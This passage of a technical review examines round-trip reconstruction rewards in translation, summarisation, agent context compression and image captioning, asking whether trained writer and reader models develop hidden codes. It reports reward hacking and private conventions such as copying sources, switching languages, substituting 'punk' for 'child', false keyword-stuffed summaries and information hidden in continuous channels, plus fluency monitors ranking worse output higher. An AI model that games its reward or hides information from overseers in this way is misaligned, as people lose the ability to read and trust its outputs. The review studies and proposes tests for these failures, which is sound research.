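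Ordinary back-translation also has noisy forms. The writer can sample its translations instead of choosing the most probable ones, or a program can damage the finished translations before the reader trains on them. Edunov and colleagues examined both methods in *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018). Both are usually meant to give the reader more varied examples. In the example with two pairs of synonyms, sampling also keeps the accidental convention from becoming fixed.

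### Dual learning rewards the writer

Dual learning restores the missing gradient. He and colleagues introduced it in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation* (2016), using two models that translate in opposite directions and, as *Improving Zero-Shot Translation of Low-Resource Languages* summarises it, give each other feedback on monolingual text. The writer's reward combines two scores:

α log m(z) + (1 − α) log r(x|z)

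The first score comes from a language model m, trained on ordinary text in the message's language, and measures how natural the message is. The second score is the round-trip reward. The weight α balances the two.

The language-model score penalises garbled messages, but it is a weaker defence against hidden codes than a KL penalty. In the quarterly-report example, every synonym was as likely as its alternative, so all 2³⁰ versions of the summary get the same language-model score, and a writer can encode three figures in its choice of version without lowering that score. The KL penalty for the same code was 20.8 nats, because it also rises when the writer stops choosing at random. The language-model score falls only when the code needs unusual words. If ordinary text uses one synonym nine times in ten, each use of the other lowers the score by the logarithm of nine, or 2.2 nats.

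### French to German by way of English

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured what happens to a message when its writer receives this kind of reward. They connected a French-to-English translation model to an English-to-German one. The second model had to produce the German translation of the French source rather than the French itself, so this was not strictly a round trip. The incentive is nearly the same, though, because the French and German sentences have the same meaning.

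Both models first learned from transcripts of TED talks. Lee and colleagues then tuned them together on image captions available in all three languages. The writer's reward was the log-probability that the reader assigned to the correct German caption, and the reader trained on the same captions. The researchers withheld the correct English captions from both models during tuning and used them to measure how far the message had drifted.

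They also capped each message at the length of the French sentence, because the writer had no incentive to stop and tended to repeat the same token.

The table gives BLEU scores for the English message and the final German. The Wikipedia and caption labels show what kind of text the language model was trained on.

| Training on captions | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Reader only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
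| Both models, no constraint | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| with images | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| with language model (Wikipedia) | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| with language model (Wikipedia) and images | 23.7 | 27.9 |
| with language model (captions) | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| with language model (captions) and images | 26.2 | 27.9 |

Without a constraint, the German score rose by 8 points and the English score fell by more than half. Most of the German improvement didn't require the drift. Tuning only the reader raised the German score to 22.4 and left the English score unchanged, so rewarding the writer added just 2 points to the German score and lowered the English score by 15.

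The drifted English was repetitive and ungrammatical. One message about an old man in a black jacket began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" until it reached the length limit. The reader still produced a German sentence about an older man in black looking at the table. Some of that could be guesswork, since men are common in image captions.

A private vocabulary is harder to explain that way. In one run, the writer used "punk" to mean "child" in 15 of the 35 development sentences whose correct English contained "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words. The reader translated "punk" as *Kind*, the German for "child", but anyone else reading the English would have misunderstood it.

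However, the drift as a whole was not an efficient code. The unconstrained pair of models produced worse German than every pair with a constraint. It should have produced the best German if the two models had invented a better language than English for their purpose. Much of the information lost from the English was not hidden elsewhere in the text for the second model to use.

### Natural grammar and preserved meaning

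The language-model constraint added the log-probability of the English message to the writer's reward, as in dual learning. It recovered much of the English score, especially when the language model was trained on captions. Some of that extra recovery may reflect a shift towards caption style, which would raise BLEU even if the meaning had drifted.

The language model constraint made the messages more grammatical but did not restore their content. Lee and colleagues measured how often words in the correct English also appeared in the message. With the language model, the rate rose from 57 to 72 percent for determiners, such as articles, but only from 38 to 39 percent for nouns, and it fell from 32 to 21 percent for adjectives. The messages also gained stray quotation marks, which are common in ordinary text but rare in captions. Substitutions like "punk" still occurred, though less often.

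The image constraint constrains the meaning of the English message. A separate model, trained to match captions with photographs, scores how well the message identifies the image that the original caption describes. This model learned English from ordinary captions and doesn't train alongside the model that writes the message, so calling a child a "punk" lowers the score even if the German translator has learned to interpret the word correctly.

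With both constraints, noun matches rose to 43 percent, and Lee and colleagues found no more substitutions of the "punk" kind. Images alone barely raised the English score, which depends heavily on grammar. Adding images to the language model constraint raised English BLEU by a further 1 to 2 points, depending on the language model. Lee and colleagues found this gain statistically significant, but they tested sentences from only one median run of each kind. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because each setting had only three runs, with a standard deviation between runs of up to 1.9 points.

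Training with images as well as the language model kept messages closer to the correct English than training with the language model alone, but an outside language model scored them as slightly less natural. A monitor that rated only fluency would therefore have ranked the worse translations higher.

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu et al., 2020) proposes a remedy that needs neither images nor a language-model score. Training begins with a student model already trained on the language. A copy of it, the teacher, trains on the task for a while and may drift. The teacher then produces a set of messages, the student learns to imitate them, and a copy of the improved student becomes the next teacher. The method reduced drift and improved task performance in both a toy signalling game and the same kind of translation game.

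The limited imitation step plausibly works as a bottleneck, because the student can easily learn regular patterns that fit its existing English from a small sample but needs more examples to learn an arbitrary substitution. The reward hasn't changed, so a convention simple enough to imitate could still pass from one generation to the next.

### Round-trip rewards for large language models

Large language models have changed the purpose of round trips. Researchers once used monolingual text mainly to produce synthetic pairs or to train language models for the target language. According to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), it now makes up most of a general model's pre-training data. The resulting model can often translate before any training specific to translation, so researchers have begun to use the round trip as a reward to improve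 that ability. In most of these systems, the same model is both writer and reader.

*DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2025) points out a basic problem with this reward. A model translates "The quick brown fox" into correct German, using *schnell* for "quick", but *schnell* comes back as "fast", and the mismatch lowers the reward. The paper attributes this to a weak reader, but a better one might not help, because *schnell* fits both English words. The writer can avoid the penalty only by marking the difference. It might reserve another German word for "quick", which would be harmless, or use an arbitrary signal that only the reader understands.

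Their remedy is to give the reader part of the source and ask only for the rest, which they illustrate mainly with mathematics. If the task is to add A and B, the reader receives A and the answer and has to return B. The message then has to supply less of the missing detail. The extra channel in Augmented CycleGAN had much the same effect for images.

She and colleagues applied the method to a translation model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on 756 translation directions among 28 languages. BLEU rose from 28.8 to 30.3, and COMET, a neural network's estimate of translation quality, rose from 87.0 to 89.1. Human raters also scored the tuned model about as highly as models that were much larger. These results show that the translations were good by ordinary standards, but not whether their wording carried extra information for the reader.

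### Copying, literal translation and the wrong language

*Learning to Translate by Translating* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of exploits. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, sampling eight translations of each sentence. When the only reward was the BLEU score between the original sentence and its reconstruction, the model quickly learned to return the source untranslated. Copying is the best possible strategy under that reward because the original sentence is very easy to recover from a copy.

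Liu and colleagues add three safeguards in their full reward. A separate model, COMETkiwi, estimates the translation's quality by comparing it directly with the source, without a human reference. A copying penalty subtracts the BLEU overlap between source and translation, and a language-mixing penalty subtracts half a point when a detector finds mixed languages. They removed these parts one at a time. The scores below are averages of BLEU and a second quality metric across eight languages.

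| Reward | Score | Failure observed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.2 | |
| Full reward | 58.5 | |
| Without COMETkiwi | 21.1 | Word-for-word translation |
| Without round-trip BLEU | 58.2 | Fluent but too free |
| Without copying penalty | 57.8 | Source words left untranslated |
| Without language penalty | 55.8 | Output in the wrong language |

Without COMETkiwi, the model translated each word separately, because the copying penalty still kept it from copying the source. A Chinese customer's complaint became "The following processing simply no word, basic are I said step". This bad English visibly preserves the choice and order of the Chinese words without using a private code, so the original is easy to rebuild.

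Under the full reward, the model still tended to translate literally, but less so. In one example, the trained model closely followed the Chinese sentence structure. Its BLEU score rose from 28.3 to 50.5 because the human reference was equally literal, but its score on the second metric fell from 85.2 to 82.5.

The wrong-language outputs included Spanish where the task called for English. Liu and colleagues conclude that Spanish made the original easier to reconstruct. Another possibility is that neither main part of the reward specifically required English, so a good Spanish translation could score well on both. A penalty of 0.1 raised the average to 57.6 and a penalty of 0.5 raised it to 58.5, but doubling the penalty to 1.0 made no further difference.

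The table also shows that removing the round trip lowered the score by only 0.3 points, while removing COMETkiwi left the model worse than before training. On a separate test of English and Chinese news, removing the round trip lowered the score more, by about 1 point. The second evaluation metric belongs to the same family as COMETkiwi, which may inflate the score of the version trained without the round trip. Even so, most of the improvement seems to have come from the external judge, COMETkiwi.

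Liu and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, so their defences consist mostly of penalties for specific faults. A model that encoded information in its choice between two good English synonyms would avoid both the copying and the language penalties, and its COMETkiwi score would probably change little. All the exploits they found were visible in the text, but they only looked for visible ones in their evaluation.

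### Rewarding only the return journey

Attia and Fikri kept closer to ordinary back-translation. Their model translates English into a language with little training data, such as Wolof or Central Aymara, and then back. They report applying reinforcement learning only to the translation back into English, so the first translation is not directly rewarded for being easy to decode. However, the two directions share weights, so the setup tests how training the second translation indirectly affects the first.

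With a reward based on overlapping characters and words, the smaller of Attia and Fikri's two models improved from 24.4 to 28.1 in Central Aymara and from 18.0 to 22.5 in Dyula, on a 100-point scale of similarity to human translations. They recognised that a round-trip reward might produce nonsense in the intermediate translation, so they had separate language models rate the translations' fluency. Fluency rose in five of the six languages and fell very slightly in Bhojpuri.

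They then replaced the reward with BLEURT, a neural network that scores how well two sentences match in meaning. The model learned to produce English that BLEURT rated highly, but its translations into Central Aymara collapsed. If the reward applied only to the English output, changes to the shared weights must have caused the collapse. This is evidence that indirect training can ruin a message, but not that it can teach the writer to use a code.

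Their standard setup also included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 against a reference model that they updated every 16 steps. Because the reference moves, the penalty limits how fast the model can change, but small changes can still add up to a large one over thousands of steps.

### Testing a translation through other languages

*TRANS-ZERO* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also uses BLEURT, but inside a search. The system generates several candidate translations of a sentence and puts each one through further translations into randomly chosen languages. With its training settings, this produces 25 reconstructions of the original per candidate. The system then trains the model to prefer candidates whose reconstructions stay consistent. It halves the score of any candidate that fails a check for the right language.

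Translating through other languages works like noise injection, because a code hidden in the choice between two Chinese synonyms would have to survive translation into, say, Russian or Italian before it reached the English reconstruction. The extra languages also seem to discourage literal translation. For an English sentence saying that the chickens will "come home to roost", a Chinese version about chickens flying back to a nest scored 0.61, while an idiomatic version about getting one's comeuppance scored 2.32. Part of that lead may come from the search finding the same sentence more than once and adding up its scores.

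One part of the scoring is easier to exploit. Each candidate receives the higher of two averages, one comparing its reconstructions with the original sentence and the other comparing them with a direct back-translation of the candidate. Zou and colleagues included the second average to allow for free translations, but it doesn't use the original, so a clear sentence on the wrong subject could score well. They report no such cases, and every search does compare its first candidates with the original.

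With this method, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached an average BLEURT score of 74.9, compared with 75.9 for the same model trained on 5 million parallel examples. BLEURT also guided the search, so this comparison may somewhat favor the method, but a different quality metric gave a similar result (83.4 compared with 83.9).

A simpler system, *PROST-LLM* (2026), applies the same idea to speech. It ranks spoken translations by how well they translate back, and trains on a pair only when the two scores differ by more than 0.1. This filter removes many near-ties, where a small difference in wording would decide the preference and where training would first reward a weak hidden code.

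None of these precautions uses an independent reader. In TRANS-ZERO, the same model writes the candidate, translates it into the other languages and reconstructs the original, so a convention that it applies consistently in all of them could survive the round trip. Measuring the steganographic gap before and after training, with an unrelated translation system as the outside reader, would test for this directly.

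## Summaries trained so that the original can be recovered

A summary should drop most of its source, whereas a good translation keeps nearly all of it. If a developer rewards a summarizer for how well a second model can rebuild the original from the summary, the reward depends on the material that the summary had to leave out.

Figures in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) imply that the language model Llama-3.1-8B needs about 3 bits of extra information per token (a word or a piece of one) to reproduce a book passage exactly. As a rough estimate, a 1,000-token article would then need about 3,000 bits. An ordinary 100-token summary can state perhaps a tenth of that, and the thirty synonyms in the quarterly-report summary held 30 bits. A summarizer therefore runs out of free word choices long before it has encoded all the missing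 detail, and each choice used this way could raise the reward.

A summary can also make the original easier to recover without hiding anything, by listing keywords. *Extractive Summary as Discrete Latent Variables* (Komatsuzaki, 2018) compared several ways of compressing a text into a short code and reconstructing it. Keeping the words with the highest tf-idf scores (those common in that text but rare in others) tied for best and clearly beat codes that a network had created. Training for reconstruction may therefore push summaries towards telegraphic English well before it pushes them towards hidden information.

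### Getting credit through sampled words

The early summarize-then-expand systems mostly used Gigaword, a news collection in which the source is an article's opening sentence, about 31 words long, and the human-written reference summary is the article's headline. Their results are given as ROUGE scores, which measure overlap with the reference on a scale from 0 to 100. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words.

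No gradient passes through the choice of a word, so each system needed another way to train the writer. *Language as a Latent Variable* (Miao and Blunsom, 2016) trained the writer with REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning, and the reader at the same time with ordinary gradients. When the writer could choose from the whole vocabulary at every position, its early samples were too poor to learn from, so Miao and Blunsom restricted it to words from the source sentence. They did this to stabilize training, but it also prevents arbitrary substitutions such as "punk" for "child". The writer can still choose which words to copy. There are 5.9 million ways to choose 8 words out of 30 without reordering them, which is enough to encode 22 bits, although most of them would read badly.

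Wang and Lee (2018), in *Learning to Encode Text as Human-Readable Summaries using Generative Adversarial Networks*, also combined REINFORCE with a reader trained jointly with the writer, and their writer could choose from 15,000 words. For each position, the writer produced a probability for every word, and the summary was sampled from those probabilities. According to a footnote, when the reader received the probabilities themselves instead of the sampled words, the writer learned to store information about the source in them, and it became hard to sample meaningful sentences.

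Of the early summarizers, this one came closest to hiding information the way CycleGAN hid photographs. It passed the reader thousands of continuous numbers per position instead of a string of words, and the reader's error could flow back through all of them. The code was easier to notice than CycleGAN's because the sampled text was visibly worse. Wang and Lee give no measurements, and they fixed the problem by passing on only the sampled words.

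The SEQ3 system (Baziotis, Androutsopoulos and colleagues, *SEQ^3*, 2019) is trained without reinforcement learning. To sample a word, it adds random noise to every word's score and picks the word with the highest result. The reader receives that one real word. During backpropagation, however, training treats the message as a blend of all the word vectors, weighted by their probabilities, so every word's score gets a gradient. This kind of approximation gives a text writer some of the information CycleGAN had. Baziotis and colleagues insisted on passing real words forward partly because they saw that passing blends would let the two networks communicate in continuous values.

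SEQ3 gave its networks about as much incentive and opportunity to develop a code as any early text system. The writer and reader were trained together and shared an encoder. During training, the summaries were 40 to 60 percent as long as the source, which left many free choices of wording. Training also hid half of the preceding words from the reader, because a reader that can predict the next word from the previous ones tends to ignore the summary. Hiding them made the reconstruction depend more on the summary.

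Baziotis and colleagues didn't look for a hidden code in SEQ3's summaries, but they noticed that the summaries tended to copy the first words of the source. They suspect this is because the model that reconstructs the source works from left to right. An early mistake leads to later ones, so the opening words help it most.

### What kept the summaries readable

Miao and Blunsom, like Baziotis and colleagues, used a KL penalty relative to a prior that does not depend on the source, so it penalizes open and hidden information alike. Miao and Blunsom gave the penalty a weight of 0.1, far below the break-even value of 1.

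They set the weight so low because their language model assigned higher probability to short sentences, and a reader given very short summaries learns to rely on the words it has already produced.

Miao and Blunsom's other safeguard was to train the same copying network on human examples, which were pairs of sentences and headlines. They describe this as a constraint on a message space that otherwise "could encode almost anything". With 500,000 pairs and no round trip, the network's summaries scored 23.4 on ROUGE-1. Adding the round trip on the same sentences raised the score to 27.0, and using all 3.8 million sentences raised it to 27.5. The summaries can be very terse. For a report that Sri Lanka had closed government schools as a military campaign escalated, the copying network, by then trained on every pair, produced "sri lankan government closure schools escalated".

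Wang and Lee used a critic trained with human headlines as examples of ordinary text. In one version, the critic scores the sentence after every word, so the summarizer gets a signal near the point where the sentence went wrong. That version reached 28.1 on ROUGE-1, compared with 21.9 for taking the source's first eight words and 33.2 for the same summarizer trained on all the source-headline pairs. Like CycleGAN's discriminators, the critic isn't given the source, so it can't penalize a sentence for being irrelevant to it.

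The balance depends on the weight given to reconstruction, which was 25 in most runs. Wang and Lee found that too high a weight produced text unlike human writing, while too low a weight sometimes produced sentences unrelated to the source. This is the clearest sign in the early work that the round-trip reward conflicted with readability, though it doesn't show what the strange text contained.

Only Baziotis and colleagues report a run without the readability term, which in their system is a language model. Removing it lowered ROUGE-1 from 25.4 to 24.5 and ROUGE-2 from 8.2 to 6.7, so the summaries still had many of the right words but in a worse order. They print no summaries from that run.

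SEQ3 also has a topic loss, which rewards a summary for containing words close in meaning to the distinctive words of the source. Removing this loss did far more damage. Training failed to converge, and ROUGE-1 fell to 3.9. The two networks apparently found no useful way to encode the source, readable or hidden, even with approximate gradients. For networks of that scale, trained nearly from scratch, this kind of failure was a bigger risk than hidden information.

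### Bad summaries without a round trip

The round trip may not be to blame for every garbled or false sentence in these papers. Fevry and Phang (2018), in *Unsupervised Sentence Compression using Denoising Auto-Encoders*, provide a useful control because their system looks similar but never rewards a summary for being easy to expand. They made a sentence 40 to 60 percent longer by mixing in words from other sentences, shuffled the result and trained a network to recover the original. After training, they gave the network an ordinary sentence and asked for half the length. It produced a shorter sentence because it had learned to remove words.

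No second model reconstructs anything from the short version, so training doesn't reward the system for encoding hidden information in it. The system still made serious mistakes. One source sentence said that share prices had risen because a weak report on economic growth raised hopes of easier interest rates, but the fairly grammatical output said that investors had reacted to "upbeat economic news". A small model from 2018 would be expected to make false statements like this even without an incentive to hide information.

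Fevry and Phang also collected human ratings, which the other early papers on Gigaword did not. Six English speakers rated grammar and preserved meaning from 1 to 5. The best version of the model scored 3.5 for grammar and 2.5 for meaning, about the same as a model trained on headlines (3.4 and 2.6), while the real headlines scored 4.1 and 3.9. Giving the network an extra vector representing the source sentence raised ROUGE-1 from 27.7 to 28.4 but lowered the ratings to 2.9 for grammar and 2.1 for meaning. Since ROUGE can rise while readers find the text worse, the fact that SEQ3 lost little ROUGE when its language model was removed is weak evidence that its text stayed readable.

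### Freezing the reader

In *The Summary Loop*, Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021) froze both the reader and the model that judges fluency, because they saw a risk that models free to change would "coordinate and cheat".

A version of GPT-2, an early text generator, writes a summary of a news article under a word limit. A program blanks out every occurrence of the article's 15 most distinctive words. A version of BERT, a language model built to fill in missing words, then guesses the blanks from the summary and the blanked article. The coverage score is the share of blanks BERT gets right minus the share it gets right without a summary (about a third on average). Another GPT-2 scores fluency by the probability it assigns to the summary. The summarizer is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of five times the coverage score plus the fluency score.

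BERT had already been trained to fill in the blanks using the first 50 words of each article as the summary, so it draws its answers from ordinary news prose. The blanks also reduce the incentive to hide information, because only fifteen words count and a decent summary has room to state several of them openly.

The summarizer still learned exploits that were visible in its summaries. In one run it wrote only sentences of the form "X talks with Y about the Z" and filled the slots with names and keywords from the article. The sentences were often false, but the keywords helped the frozen BERT wherever they appeared. Laban and colleagues penalized any summary with a word that had occupied the same position in more than half of the last 100 summaries, as well as repeated three-word phrases and unfinished sentences. In the final models, at most 5 percent of summaries broke any one of these rules.

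The finished summaries scored higher than human ones on both parts of the reward, with 0.404 against 0.392 for coverage and 0.627 against 0.612 for fluency. The paper's first author then checked 200 of them by hand, without knowing which system had written each one, and found that 24 percent contradicted the article and 18 percent contained an ungrammatical sentence. One summary said that British couples were choosing religious ceremonies, when the article reported that religious services had fallen out of favour. The false version contains the same keywords as a true one, so it is just as useful for filling in the blanks.

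Laban and colleagues report no run without the fluency score. They argue that a summarizer trained without it would have no incentive to use punctuation or pronouns, since the program never blanks them out.

| System | Reader | How the writer learns | Readability term | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and Blunsom | Trained jointly | Reinforcement learning | Language model, plus human examples | None reported |
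| Wang and Lee | Trained jointly | Reinforcement learning | Critic | None reported |
| Fevry and Phang | None | Repairing noisy sentences | None needed | Does not apply |
| Baziotis and colleagues | Trained jointly | Approximate gradients | Language model | ROUGE-2 fell from 8.2 to 6.7 |
| Laban and colleagues | Frozen | Reinforcement learning | Language model, plus rule-based penalties | None reported |

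A writer can still learn to exploit a frozen reader's quirks, as adversarial examples do. Scoring the same summaries with a second, unrelated fill-in model would help reveal this, but Laban and colleagues don't report doing so.

### Summaries that other models can use

*SumOne* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) uses a method close to the Summary Loop's to compress the histories of AI agents. An agent that searches the web or edits code builds up a long record of actions and results, and rereading all of it at every step takes a lot of compute. *SumOne* trains a small 2-billion-parameter model to summarize this record. The training procedure splits the old history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them. A frozen 9-billion-parameter model then generates a reconstruction of the hidden blocks from the summary and the text left visible. A third model scores how much of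 each block was recovered and how much of the reconstruction the original supports. The reward is the sum of those two scores minus a small penalty for length.

The training includes no fluency score or KL penalty. The protection comes from the frozen reader, from a prompt that sets out headings and asks for a brief readable without the original conversation, and probably from the short training run of 600 steps.

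Zhang and colleagues then gave the summaries to five agents, none of which had served as the reader. The table compares each agent's scores with the full history, its own summaries and SumOne's summaries. The coding score is the share of real software problems solved. The search score combines the precision and completeness of the answers and has a maximum of 1.

| Agent | Coding: full | Coding: own | Coding: SumOne | Search: full | Search: own | Search: SumOne |
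|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Every agent did better with SumOne's summaries than with its own, so much of the summaries' usefulness can't depend on conventions shared only by the writer and the 9-billion-parameter reader. Two of the agents were connected to the training. The Qwen agent comes from the same model family as the writer and the reader, and the DeepSeek model had served as the judge. The results don't consistently suggest that these connections helped the two agents use the summaries. Compared with working from the full history, they lost the least performance on coding but the most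 on search.

The reconstruction reward also seems to have helped. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a model that graded each summary directly, the Qwen agent's scores fell to 0.54 on coding and 0.41 on search.

This is the best evidence so far that a round-trip objective can produce summaries that outsiders can use. It doesn't rule out that a good summary also contains a small code, because the other agents would ignore the code. Zhang and colleagues would have to measure the steganographic gap on the hidden blocks to find one. They also report no test with human readers.

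### Agents that write notes to themselves

SumOne trains the summarizer and the agent separately. Other methods train an agent to write its own notes. *MemAgent* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to keep a text memory of what seems relevant as it reads a long document. The model trained on sequences of 60,000 tokens and then handled 3.5 million with no more than 8,000 in view at a time. SUPO, a method from 2025, extends the idea to agents that use tools. According to *ContextPilot* (2026), the same model writes the summaries and takes the actions, and training optimizes both together. *ACM* (2026) adds that the model thereby learns to act on summaries instead of the raw history.

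In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, published a fuller account of one such agent, its coding model Composer. Cassano and Rush explain in *Training Composer for longer horizons* that Composer works until its context reaches a set length, when a short prompt asks it for a summary. Composer thinks, writes the summary, and continues with only that and a few items such as its remaining plan. A long task can involve several of these handovers. The final reward for the task applies to every token in the chain, so training reinforces summaries that led to success along with the actions that followed them.

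This method has most of the structure of a round trip. The same model both writes and reads the summaries, as in most of the recent translation systems. Cassano and Rush mention no penalty for unreadable summaries.

The difference is that training rewards Composer for the finished task and doesn't require it to reproduce the earlier history from its summary. A missing detail matters only if the task depends on it and the agent can't get it back another way. For instance, Composer can reopen a file, so the summary can include the file's path instead of its contents. Including most of the 3,000 missing bits from the news article wouldn't increase such a reward.

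The training signal is also much weaker, because one final score covers hundreds of actions and will rarely depend on whether a summary says "start" or "begin". *FoldAct* (2025) points out a related weakness, that summaries receive only about a tenth of the gradient if they make up a tenth of an agent's output. It therefore gives summaries their own rewards, one for retaining information and one for avoiding hallucination. A reward for retention brings back some of the round trip's incentive to hide information, depending on how the developer measures retention.

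Composer's summaries average about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 5,000 for those produced with a carefully tuned prompt, and they halve the errors that compression causes on Cursor's own benchmark. Composer may be better at selecting what to keep, or it may be writing in a denser private shorthand. The one summary that Cursor has published suggests better selection, though the company chose it. The task was to get the game *Doom* running on a simulated processor, and Composer reduced more than 100,000 tokens of work to a page of headings, file paths, fixed bugs and unsolved problems. The page includes a to-do list "for the next assistant", and another engineer could plausibly continue from it.

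A limited search found no published test in which a person or a different model took over from a self-summarizing agent with only its summary to go on. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports a related test, in which a summarizing prompt tuned on one model, MiniMax-M3, also worked on another, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which scored 84.5 percent with it and 82.7 percent with no compression. But Kimi read its own summaries, so this tested whether the prompt transfers between models, not whether one model can use another's summaries. A developer could easily test the latter by stopping Composer after a summary, letting an unrelated coding model finish the job, and checking whether that model does worse with Composer's summary than with one from a model that never had this training.

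### Between task success and recovery

Several systems score a compressed text by how well another model can use it in place of the original. *CoMem* (2026) trains a separate memory model to compress an agent's history, and rewards that model when the frozen agent takes the same action with the compressed memory as it would with the full history. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) has a writer summarize a record of answered questions, then scores how well a decoder can use the summary to recover past answers and predict new ones.

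*MaxIM*, a Google system (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026), rewards a summary for helping a pretrained model predict what the task will need, such as the answers to questions about a paper the agent is still reading. Jeong and colleagues argue that this reward is dangerous on its own. Many histories lead to the same answer, so a summarizer can earn a high reward by inventing plausible text that merely correlates with the answer.

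To address this, Jeong and colleagues add a second reward for how much the new summary reveals about the previous summary and the latest input. This is close to a round-trip reward, and it is meant to keep summaries truthful. It should discourage invented details that vary at random, because they reveal nothing about the history, but it would not discourage those that vary systematically with the history, like the imaginary factory whose location depended on the company's margins. The combination seems to help in practice, as they report better factual grounding than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

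### When the message need not be text

All these summaries are made of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 possible tokens, so one token can carry at most 17 bits. A vector of continuous numbers in the same position can carry far more, and some research on compressing long prompts uses such vectors instead of tokens. In an in-context autoencoder, a lightly adapted language model encodes a text into a few vectors, and the original model, kept frozen, decodes them. Kuratov and colleagues put its effective compression at about four to one, and say that lossless methods of this kind rarely exceed ten to one.

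"Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again" tested how much text a vector could hold by optimizing the vector directly instead of using an encoder. Gradient descent adjusted a separate vector for each text, placed in front of a frozen model, until the model predicted that text. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough to recover passages of up to 1,568 tokens at 99 percent accuracy. The test supplied the correct preceding tokens at each step, which makes it somewhat easier than unaided generation. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, recovered 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors.

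For strings of random words, the limit with Llama-3.1-8B fell to 792 tokens, but the information recovered hardly changed, at about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words. The token limit is higher for books because the vector has to supply only what the model can't predict, and ordinary prose is fairly predictable. 4,900 bits is nearly 290 times what one token can carry and over 160 times what the thirty synonyms held.

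The reader in this experiment was frozen and had never been trained to interpret such vectors. Freezing therefore offers much less protection when the message is continuous, because some vectors will make an unmodified model reproduce almost any passage. Finding them took a separate optimization for each text, and trained encoders come nowhere near the same density. Still, the result suggests that the most effective restriction in the early summarizers was the requirement to pass on real words. Wang and Lee's writer started hiding information as soon as they removed that requirement.

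Some developers now combine text with vectors. *REMORY* (2026) keeps an agent's written summary and adds a learned vector representation of what the summary leaves out. This representation is trained on how well a frozen agent can predict what comes next. The extra channel should reduce the incentive to hide information in the text, as it did for images in Augmented CycleGAN. But a person who checks the written summary sees only part of what the agent is using. Speed is one practical obstacle to relying more on vectors, since Cassano and Rush describe vector methods as still much slower than text.

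## Captions trained to regenerate an image

An ordinary caption leaves out nearly all the detail in a photograph, so a captioning model has an incentive to include extra detail when it is rewarded for captions that let a second model reconstruct the image. Two systems from 2023 trained captioning models this way. One trained the image generator from scratch alongside the captioning model, while the other used a pretrained text-to-image model with frozen weights.

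### Pictures spelled out in RoBERTa's vocabulary

Liu, Yan and Abbeel (2023), in *Language Quantized AutoEncoders*, wanted to connect images to text without using any captioned images. Their system, LQAE, divides an image into a 16-by-16 grid and computes a vector h for each square. It replaces each vector with z, the nearest word vector from RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words. The message is therefore 256 tokens long. LQAE hides about half of the tokens at random and feeds the rest to RoBERTa, which stays frozen. An image decoder then rebuilds the picture x̂ from RoBERTa's output. Training minimises

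L = ‖x − x̂‖² + β‖h − z‖² − α log p(z|zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second keeps the encoder's vectors close to real tokens. In the third, zₘ is the message with some tokens hidden, so the loss falls when RoBERTa can predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. That term favours text that looks like language, but its weight α is only 0.001.

RoBERTa has learned which words tend to occur together, but not what the things they name look like. The image decoder is the only part of the reader that could associate "dog" with pictures of dogs, and it learns from whatever the encoder sends. If the encoder and decoder used words about rivers for dogs, the reconstructions could be just as good. Liu and colleagues point this out with the same example.

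The messages are obvious gibberish made up of surnames, place names and word fragments. One includes "Robinson poundooth Booth 1952 1952 Andrew rye McD".

LQAE's tokens evidently have some structure that an outside language model can pick up from examples, even though a person can't read them. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the messages for a few labelled images and asked it to name the class of a new one. With two classes and three examples of each, it was right 68 percent of the time, against 50 percent for picking a label at random. When they instead assigned a standard image autoencoder's tokens to RoBERTa's words, average accuracy across the two-class tests fell from 54 to 3 percent.

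Noise didn't make the text readable either. Hiding half the tokens adds a lot of noise, but a message of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 can hold 4,000 bits, which leaves plenty of room for redundancy. This noise limits how much a message can carry, but it doesn't favour ordinary meanings over arbitrary ones. Raising α to 1 didn't help outsiders, and average accuracy in the two-class tests fell to 40 percent.

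### De-Diffusion and its frozen reader

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *De-Diffusion Makes Text a Strong Cross-Modal Interface*, worried that a jointly trained pair would produce a cipher, so they used a frozen text-to-image diffusion model as the reader. Such a model learns to remove noise from images with the help of a text description. De-Diffusion adds a random amount of noise to the source image and gives the reader the noisy image xₜ together with the writer's text z. The loss is the one that originally trained the reader:

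L = E‖v − v̂(xₜ, t, z)‖²

Here t is the noise level, v is a fixed mixture of the clean image and the noise, and v̂ is the reader's estimate of v. Text lowers the loss when it supplies information the noisy image no longer shows.

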